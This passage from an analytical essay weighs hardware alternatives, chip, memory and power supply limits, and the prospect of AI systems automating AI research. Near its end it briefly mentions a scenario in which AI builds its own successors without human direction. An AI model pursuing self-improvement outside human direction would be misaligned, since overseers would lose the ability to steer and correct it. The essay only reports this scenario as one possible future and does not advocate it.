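At the same density, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 350 such chips. They can't be used for training, because training changes the weights, although Taalas allows small adjustments through a separate set of changeable weights. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months, which is quick for a chip but slow in a field where a leading model may be out of date within half a year. The method suits a stable model with many users.

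### Computing with currents and light

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it. If the chip applies a voltage Vᵢ to each row of a grid, the current that flows out of column j is

Iⱼ = Σ GᵢⱼVᵢ, summed over all rows i

where Gᵢⱼ is the conductance where row i meets column j. This is a matrix multiplication, done by the physics of the grid in one step, and the weights never move. Such chips could in principle avoid much of the data movement that Dettmers describes.

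Analog chips are hard to make precise because conductances vary from device to device and drift over time. The chip also has to convert each current back into a digital number, and every extra bit of precision multiplies the converter's energy use by roughly two to four. In 2023 IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five analog chips. Researchers at IBM and ETH Zurich later retrained language models of up to 3.8 billion parameters to tolerate analog noise (*Analog Foundation Models*, 2025). The retrained models did about as well as ordinary ones with 4-bit weights, but the researchers simulated the noise on conventional hardware instead of running the models on analog chips.

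Training is even harder. One training step may change a weight by a hundredth of a percent, and a device with 1% noise can't reliably record a change that small. Frequent rewriting also wears out some of the devices. Attention is a problem even for serving, because it multiplies two sets of numbers that both change with every text, so the chip can't store either in advance.

Photonic chips encode numbers in the strength or phase of light. Optical components multiply the numbers, and detectors add up the results. In 2025, Lightmatter showed a photonic processor that could run a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, almost as accurately as a digital chip. Light is fast and loses little energy as it travels, but it is hard to store, and optical parts are far larger than transistors. Converting between light and electrical signals for each layer of the model can use up much of the energy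 saved.

Hardware that combines optical and electronic processors has trained larger models. *Optical training of large-scale Transformers and deep neural networks with direct feedback alignment* (2024) describes using it to train transformers with over a billion parameters. The method replaces backpropagation with a simpler rule that sends the error back through fixed random matrices. The optical processor did only the multiplications by those matrices, and ordinary electronics did the rest. This is evidence that light can do part of the computation in training, but frontier developers use backpropagation because models generally learn better with it.

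### Computing with spikes

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons communicate. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and sends a brief signal, or spike, only when the total passes a threshold. Inactive neurons use almost no power, so the chip saves a lot of power if most of them are inactive most of the time.

Researchers have run a 370-million-parameter language model designed to avoid ordinary matrix multiplication on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. They estimated up to three times the speed of a comparable transformer on a small GPU, using half the energy. That is encouraging, but Kimi K3 is more than 7,000 times as large as the model they ran.

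Training is the main obstacle here too. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in a weight would change the output, but a small change usually doesn't affect whether a neuron spikes. Researchers therefore treat the threshold as smooth during training, and they generally train on GPUs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences built SpikingBrain, a pair of brain-inspired language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, and trained them on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

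### Why chip-type lock-in is stronger for training

Alternative chips make it easier to serve models by holding constant something that training has to change, such as the weights, or by giving up precision that training needs. Every frontier model whose training hardware is public was trained on matrix accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), designed by Google, Amazon or Nvidia. Wafer-scale chips are the alternative closest to being suitable for frontier training, because they use the same arithmetic and training method as those accelerators and mainly need more evidence that they work at scale.

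Faster serving could still speed up part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which is the same work as serving. A laboratory could generate the attempts on wafer-scale chips, update the weights on GPUs, and then copy the new weights back to the wafer-scale chips. If generation were ten times faster, a ten-hour attempt would take one hour, and the model could learn from much longer tasks in the same number of weeks. A chip with its model built in couldn't be used this way, because its weights would be out of date after the first update.

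Chip-type lock-in is therefore real, but it limits LLMs less than it limits alternative approaches. Transformers already run well on the chips that companies can buy in large numbers. Researchers whose learning method needs spikes or analog currents would have to show its value on machines thousands of times smaller than a frontier cluster, or simulate it slowly on GPUs.

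## Can enough chips, memory and power be supplied?

A laboratory that switches from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium still depends on the same few factories, so supply-chain lock-in affects every company that trains frontier models. How much it limits them depends on how fast the factories can expand and how many chips can work together on one model.

### From lithography machine to data center

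An accelerator starts as a blank silicon wafer. A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on the wafer with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. TSMC uses them to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, while three other companies stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then sets the dies and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), is needed because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the dies and the HBM.

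Most of the capacity figures in the table come from Epoch AI. The packaging estimate comes from *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes Taiwanese reporting, and the equipment delay comes from *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

| Stage | Main suppliers | Recent capacity | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | About 50 sold per year, 2023 to 2025 | A year or more per machine |
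| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | 3.2 to 3.5 million per year in 2025 | Two to three years for a new factory |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About $35 billion in 2025 | Two to three years for a new factory |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | About 130,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026 | Seven to nine months for equipment alone |
| Data centers | Many | Largest site equals 1.5 million H100s | About two years for a gigawatt site |

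### Which stage is tightest

Packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main shortage. All three HBM makers had sold nearly everything they could produce, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. Epoch AI expected this shortage to last through 2027. It also found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components between early 2024 and late 2025, which is consistent with a memory shortage.

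In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called capacity for CoWoS packaging "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. By September TSMC was also short of capacity for its two most advanced generations of logic, 3nm and 2nm (Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). HBM is probably still the tightest stage, but if its supply suddenly increased, packaging and logic capacity would soon limit production.

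TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from roughly 15,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025. According to current reports, it will reach 130,000 by the end of 2026, at least 200,000 in 2027 and 260,000 by 2028. On those figures, annual growth would slow from 86% in 2026 to about 54% in 2027 and 30% in 2028. But TSMC has beaten its plans before. In 2024, Epoch AI reported that TSMC was aiming to grow capacity by 60% per year through 2026. From about 34,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024, that would have given only 87,000 by the end of 2026, compared with the 130,000 now expected.

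### Why replacing Nvidia doesn't help much

Google's newest TPUs use TSMC's 3nm process, and Nvidia's Rubin generation is moving to it. Both need HBM and CoWoS, as does Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates of their share of CoWoS range from 80% to over 90%. So little is left over that making an extra TPU or Trainium chip often means making one fewer GPU. Chen reports that Amazon's chip designers obtained more 3nm capacity in 2026, for example, but it came from a total that was already too small to meet demand from TSMC's customers.

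By contrast, the same four companies used only about 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. AI companies can therefore get more of these wafers by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new factory.

Some chips therefore have a supply advantage, regardless of their speed. Cerebras's wafer-scale processor needs neither HBM nor CoWoS, so a company that used it could avoid the two stages of production where AI companies already take nearly all the output. The processor still depends on TSMC, which makes the wafers.

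### What China has done without full access

Because the supply chain is so narrow, a few governments can shut a country out of much of it. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and extended the restrictions to HBM in December 2024. It has since loosened some of the rules on chips, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers.

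Chinese companies prepared by stockpiling HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 alone. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments would be enough for about 875,000 processors. China's largest chip maker, SMIC, makes Ascend processors with older lithography machines, which need several exposures to print what an EUV machine prints in one. The extra exposures raise costs and ruin more chips.

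Chinese models have done much better than these obstacles would suggest. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links to comply with the 2022 rules. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of the example run in the first section. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models.

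However, it is easier to follow than to lead. Chinese developers can read published research, rent chips in other countries and train on the outputs of American models. Two people familiar with the developers told Reuters (November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*) that training on those outputs was one of several factors. China's record is good evidence that a country can stay close to the frontier with much less computation, but weaker evidence that anyone could reach superintelligence first that way.

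### Electricity

In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips did. New transmission lines in the United States took about ten years, new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. AI companies have avoided some of these delays by generating their own electricity, for example with gas turbines at the Colossus sites in Memphis.

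Building power plants for AI is affordable because they cost much less than the chips they supply. Epoch AI estimated that an H100 needs 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included. A gas plant costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captures its carbon emissions, so the generating capacity for one H100 costs about $1,500 to $4,000, compared with about $30,000 for the chip. Even buyers with enough money have to wait for equipment, though, and three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines.

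Power has delayed individual projects, but it hasn't stopped sites from growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Planned sites suggest slower growth. The largest site now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. If the trend continued, the largest in January 2028 would have about 6 million, but the largest Epoch AI expects by then is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million.

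### How large a run the chips allow

Suppose a developer has 500,000 accelerators, each delivering 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, and trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

At 40% utilization, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, so this cluster is equivalent to 1.25 million H100s. That is slightly less computing power than Colossus 2 has now. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run could train a model with 6 trillion active parameters on 120 trillion tokens of text.

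Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. The run above is almost nine times as large. Developers rarely publish these figures, so newer models have probably used more compute than Grok 4, but outsiders don't know how much more.

Epoch AI projected in 2024 that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, if computation for the largest runs kept growing fourfold per year. That is 46 times the size of the run above. At that growth rate, a developer starting from that run at the end of 2026 would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in autumn 2029, and one starting from Grok 4 would reach it in late 2029. The projection of total scale has therefore held up well so far, at least for the hardware. The projection's ranking of the obstacles looks less accurate, because memory and packaging have been at least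 as scarce as power.

A shortage of text may be a bigger problem. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than twice the central estimate of how much public human-written text is available.

### Making the chips work together

Half a million chips training one model have to exchange results constantly. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modeled how this affects chip utilization. A developer can split the work by giving each chip different pieces of text, layers, experts or slices of a matrix. With any of these methods, adding chips to the same job leaves each chip with less arithmetic for every number it sends or receives. For H100s in groups of eight, they estimated that utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a three-month run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸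 FLOP, five times the size of the run above.

Past that point, more chips still make training faster, only less efficiently. Latency sets a harder limit. A model updates its parameters after each batch of text, and the next batch has to wait for the update. If there are D tokens in total and b tokens per batch, the run needs D/b updates, one after another. In each update, data passes forward and backward through L blocks of layers, with two matrix multiplications per block in each direction. If each multiplication takes at least t seconds, including communication, then

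minimum training time = (D/b) × 4L × t

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use batches of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and 9 microseconds, so every update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The run above would need 30 million updates, which would take at least 30 hours, far less than its 100 days. But the minimum rises tenfold for every hundredfold increase in FLOP, because larger models need more text. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the minimum reaches three months, and adding chips cannot shorten it.

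Larger batches would reduce the number of updates. A batch gives the training algorithm a noisy estimate of which way to change the parameters, and more text makes the estimate more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a 2018 formula for this:

improvement per update = maximum improvement / (1 + B/b)

where B measures the noise. When b equals B, an update achieves half the maximum. Doubling the batch raises this to two thirds, so the developer pays for twice the computation and gets a third more progress.

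The usable batch size, B, grows as models improve, but nobody is sure how fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows as the 1/6 power of training computation, while DeepSeek researchers had found an exponent of about 1/3. Using 1/3 raises the point where utilization starts to fall from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, a larger change than any hardware improvement Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered would produce.

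Better hardware can also raise the limit on efficient training. If any number of H100s could use the fast links that join a group of eight, the limit would rise to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cutting latency tenfold as well would raise it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Some existing machines already use fast links to join more chips, with 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's racks and 9,216 chips in one of Google's TPU groups, so the original limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is probably too low for them.

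### Training at several sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can split a training run among several sites. Distance isn't a serious obstacle. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber around the United States. Exchanging updates over it would take 110 milliseconds, which would allow about 240 million updates in 300 days.

The amount of data matters more. With batches of 60 million tokens, the run above needs 2 million updates, or one every 4.3 seconds. Exchanging one byte of corrections for each of 6 trillion parameters takes about 1.9 seconds over a link of 51 terabits per second, the capacity of the data center switch in Epoch AI's example. The developer can lay more fiber or exchange the corrections while the chips are computing.

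DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, avoids most of the exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. In the first experiments, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, and the model was about as good. A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the model at a time and compresses the changes to 4 bits per parameter. The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents. That is far fewer than 6 trillion parameters, so it is still uncertain how well the method works for the largest models. Large companies may not need it, since they can afford the fiber. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work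 on the same training jobs.

### Who pays, and who objects

For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, new investors or higher revenue.

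The cost of a single run is easier to judge. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents at $35 billion, so the cluster for the run above would cost about $62 billion. If the cluster lasts four years, using it for 100 days costs around $4 billion. If chips keep improving by 49% per year and training takes nine months, the cluster for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $350 billion, nearly half of what the four companies plan to spend on everything in 2026. This is consistent with the projection in Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* that frontier models will require hundreds of billions of dollars.

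Investors became less willing to pay for this in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). But the leading laboratories could still raise money, and Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November. Lower share prices also take time to affect construction, because companies have already ordered the chips and signed the leases for the next year or two.

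Residents object to data centers because of their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Their opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks it. Many of these projects go ahead later or somewhere else. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large data center, and the developer pursued the project outside the city with a design that used less water. Local refusals therefore mostly add delay and cost. National or state restrictions would be harder to avoid, though a company could still build abroad. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates is due to reach 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028, if the US government keeps allowing chip exports.

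### Slower growth or a ceiling

A shortage can slow the growth of training runs without limiting their eventual size. Suppose a developer finishes the run of 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026. The table shows when the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at different growth rates. The first and third rates are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Growth per year | Basis | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
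| 5 times | Trend in the largest runs since 2020 | Spring 2029 |
| 4 times | Epoch AI's 2024 projection | Autumn 2029 |
| 2.5 times | Growth in new chip capacity | Early 2031 |
| 1.49 times | Better chips on a flat budget | Mid-2036 |

The largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, which can't continue forever. Developers still have room to take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Developers can also train for longer, which Epoch AI says has supplied about a third of past growth. But it expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, at about nine months, because a developer that starts later with better chips and methods can still finish with a better model. After that, growth should move toward the rate in the third row. The delay of a year and a half would upset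 many forecasts, but it would do little to settle whether LLMs can reach superintelligence.

Even if chip sales stopped growing, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might still be possible. If TPUs make up nearly a quarter of new capacity, the world now adds the equivalent of 8 to 9 million H100s every three months. At that rate, it would add about 100 million in three years. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the run would need almost 20 million, so a developer with a fifth of the new chips could do it around the end of 2029. Epoch AI also estimated that runs as large as 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would be possible by 2030 if TSMC devoted all its most advanced capacity to AI.

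The fourth row is the more serious threat to scaling. If revenue falls short and budgets stop growing, developers would wait about ten years for a run they now expect in three, and anyone who thinks such a run is necessary for superintelligence would have to push back their forecast. A war or blockade around Taiwan would be worse, because most of TSMC's advanced factories are there, and its American factory has relied on Taiwan for chip packaging. Existing data centers would keep working, so a developer could still do the run of 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Larger runs would have to wait for new factories elsewhere.

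## Could language models design their own replacement?

If chips keep improving at the recent rate, a fixed budget will buy about 54 times as much computation in ten years. A training method that achieved the same results with a fiftieth of the computation would provide nearly the same gain as soon as someone found it. The indirect route depends on LLMs finding methods like this or designing a new architecture or chip.

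### The research loop

A researcher proposes an idea, writes the code to test it, runs the experiment and reads the result, which suggests the next idea. In the basic form of recursive self-improvement, an LLM would do all four steps, and the improvements it found would go into the next model, which should then be better at all four.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) warns that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. Suppose the four steps take equal time and AI makes three of them ten times as fast. The loop then takes 32.5% of its original time, so research goes about three times as fast. However much faster those three steps become, the total gain can't exceed fourfold, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that the slow step at Anthropic is now people reviewing code.

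People also still choose the direction of the research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents did more in every phase in August 2026 than in January, though high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. A decision takes fewer words than a program, so that share would be small even if agents made many of the decisions. But OpenAI states that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

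Anthropic has tested a narrower kind of judgment by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult moments taken from real research sessions. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing the problem, and Anthropic still considers people better at deciding which problems matter and when to give up on an approach.

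### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) has the most detailed public figures. In October, agents finished without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

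OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now assign harder work, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks suit agents. Success rates also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. At the average rate of 46% per task, an agent would complete five tasks in a row without help only about 2% of the time.

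Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts this share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models do the rating, so the figure would be inflated if they tended to overrate Claude's part. The 26% may also be the easiest part of the work. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, research would go only 35% faster. Claude also helps with the rest, so the true gain could be larger.

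Estimates of the overall speedup vary widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold. But people are poor judges of how much AI tools speed them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is little reason to think that people have become better at estimating the speedup.

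In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic models, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. For example, if code counts for a third of a researcher's work and output is a product of its parts, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2.

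Kwa's argument relies on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, one reason for doubt is that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. Anthropic's own estimate is lower than Kwa's. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company judged in its August risk report that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

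Outsiders can't check most of these figures. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of automated research, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that it relied substantially on non-public evidence.

### Methods that machines have found

The clearest case of a machine finding part of a leading LLM's design is older than ChatGPT and didn't involve a language model. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had a program combine simple mathematical functions and test the results in small image-recognition networks. The best was Swish, which in its usual form is

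f(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

Other researchers had already proposed this function, but the search made it popular. In 2020 Noam Shazeer built it into a feed-forward layer called SwiGLU, which the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models use. So an automated search on tiny networks can find something that still helps in models many thousands of times larger. But Swish is a small improvement to one component, and people worked out how to fit it into the transformer.

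A 2025 project called ASI-Arch used LLMs for the whole research loop. Its agents ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 106 designs for linear attention, a relative of the state-space layers described earlier. The researchers compared this to AlphaGo's victory over a human champion. However, they tested only small models, and the gains were modest.

Leading companies rarely publish their newest methods, so the lack of a famous AI-designed architecture is weak evidence that AI hasn't contributed. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has helped produce insights about pretraining, but how much it contributed is unclear. An insight could be anything from noticing a bug in a training run to inventing a new learning rule, and only a new learning rule would be a step toward replacing LLMs.

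### Pachocki's forecast for 2027

In his November essay, Pachocki made a much larger prediction, that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027, as quoted in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). "Similar" refers to the rapid series of results in mathematics. Lorica takes the forecast to mean that AI itself would help make the discoveries.

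Cotra and Denain measured a sevenfold faster fall in loss, which is consistent with Pachocki's view, but a backlog of unused research and computation could also explain it. Huxiu also cites a METR estimate that the abilities of Anthropic's models are growing 1.9 times as fast as the historical trend, though this could have other explanations too.

The comparison with mathematics is uncertain because a program can check a proof with little compute, while a new training method has to be tested by experiment. Claude discarded 650 ideas before its first result about the zeta function. The table shows how long 650 failed experiments of different sizes would occupy the previous section's cluster of 500,000 accelerators, which delivers 5 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second.

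| Size of each experiment | Time for 650 failures |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 22 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 days |
| 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (a full run) | 178 years |

A rapid series of advances in 2027 is plausible if the ideas can be shown to work in small training runs, but close to impossible if each idea needs a full-scale one.

Other forecasts are later. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it has reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research by about 2032. Pachocki's forecast could still come true before either date, since models can make many discoveries while people direct them.

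### Can thinking make up for scarce chips?

If experiments use up all the available computation, a thousand more AI researchers might only make the queue longer. Economists describe this kind of problem with a formula for how two inputs combine. Let L be the amount of research labor, human and artificial, and K the computation for experiments, with both equal to 1 today. If the two have equal weight, research output is

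Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(L × K), and above 1 either input can largely replace the other.

Suppose AI multiplies research labor by 100. The result depends almost entirely on σ.

| σ | Output with the same chips | Output with ten times the chips | Limit with unlimited labor and the same chips |
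|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 18 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 28 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 30 times | 43 times | none |

In the first row, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would only double the pace, and adding chips would help far more. In the last row, a limited supply of chips would hardly slow the AI researchers.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared how each company's spending on staff and computation changed with the relative prices of the two. Their first estimate was about 2.6, which means labor can easily replace computation. The estimate fell to about zero when they instead measured computation by the number of experiments near the size of a leading model that a company could run with it. By that measure, a company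 with ten times the chips can run no more experiments if leading models have also become ten times as large.

Both estimates come from only four companies and from a period when nearly all the labor was human, so neither reliably predicts what happens when labor grows a hundredfold. But the difference between them shows that the main disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

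Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has argued that σ is between about 0.8 and 1. He reasons that better researchers save computation by choosing better experiments, stopping failing ones early and learning more from small ones. His reasoning is sensible, but the range comes more from judgment than measurement.

OpenAI's researchers have provided some indirect evidence. EconoTimes reports that in a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computation, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents multiply each person's labor by about 1.67. If labor and computation have equal weights, trading 30% of the computation for that gain breaks even at a σ of about 0.54, close to the table's first row. But if computation has a weight of 59%, the same answers fit a σ of 1. In both cases,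 agents raise the team's output by only about a quarter with its existing chips.

The same formula could reconcile Anthropic's figures. If its researchers' labor really had grown fourfold with no extra computation, output would double at a σ of 1 and grow to 1.6 times its previous level at a σ of 0.5. Individual researchers could therefore be four times as productive even though the company's research isn't yet twice as fast.

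Chips seem to be scarce inside OpenAI. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of GPUs assigned to them fell by 59.2% within a week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the decline. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, although the value of those experiments is unknown. OpenAI also expects computation to matter more as AI removes other bottlenecks. It reports a record number of experiments per researcher, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that available computation grew too, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

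### Ideas that work small and fail large

Both sides can cite the history of Muon, a rule for updating a network's parameters during training. Keller Jordan and other programmers developed it in 2024 without a supercomputer, partly through a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Within a year, Moonshot had used a version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

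However, it needed changes to work at scale. Moonshot first had to add a term that keeps the parameters from growing too large and adjust the size of the updates. Its engineers then discovered, only by training larger models, that some of the values inside the attention layers grew out of control, so they added a way to limit them.

Laboratories can reduce the risk by testing an idea in several small models and extrapolating the results to larger ones. AI can run and analyze many more of these tests than people can. Extrapolation is less reliable for an unfamiliar architecture, because the trend may change at a size nobody has tried. Researchers have spent nearly a decade learning how transformers behave as they grow, so the loop is likely to improve transformers before it replaces them.

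### Will the gains speed up or run out?

Even with enough chips, good ideas may become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of training efficiency takes 12 months, and each later doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each doubling also improves the AI systems doing the research enough to double its pace, the second doubling takes nine months and the third less than seven. Ten doublings, which make training about a thousand times more efficient, take under four years. If each doubling raises the pace of research by only 20%, each takes longer than the one before, and ten take about 33 years.

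With a σ of 0.5 and a fixed supply of computation, the pace can never more than double, so the loop would soon slow down however clever the AI became. One way around this limit is to make the software more efficient. A method that trains the same model with half the computation also lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips, so better software would increase both inputs to research at once. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks gains in computing efficiency are already a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. But if useful tests have to be near the size of the latest models, and those models keep growing, laboratories will use the saved computation to run larger tests instead of more of them.

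Dettmers would add that a thousandfold gain is impossible, since he expects even a superintelligence only to fill gaps in what AI can already do. But people learn from far less text than LLMs do, which suggests that such a gain is possible. Still, a model could know that a better way of learning exists without knowing how to build it, and Sutskever's worry that LLMs generalize badly applies most strongly to ideas for new ways of learning.

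### Would the loop escape GPUs?

Without intervention, the loop would probably tie AI more closely to present-day chips. Agents test ideas on the hardware their company owns, and success usually means a lower loss for the same time or money. An agent optimizing for this will reject a method that learns well but runs slowly on GPUs, as human researchers have, but faster and more often. ASI-Arch shows how a search can stay tied to GPUs. It started from DeltaNet, a layer that researchers had already adapted to run in parallel on them, so its 106 designs were variations on a layer that already suited the hardware.

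AI's work on chips has followed the same pattern. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google put the change into an upcoming TPU. The change slightly improves a matrix accelerator, which makes other kinds of chip slightly less competitive.

A company that wanted to escape this could reward ideas for needing less text or fewer FLOP, instead of for training faster. It could afford to test them. One percent of the 100-day run in the previous section is 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and costs about $40 million. Even if an unusual method ran at a hundredth of the transformer's speed, that would pay for 430 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each. Some ideas also never got a fair trial because nobody had time to write fast code for them, and AI-written kernels make that problem easier to solve.

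A method that succeeded in those trials could justify a new chip, and AI could help design it. But chips take years to design and make, and the AI would have to keep running on GPUs until the new one was ready. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the most extreme, AI builds its own successors without people directing the work. Even then, Anthropic expects computation to determine how fast the work goes, according to gentic.news.
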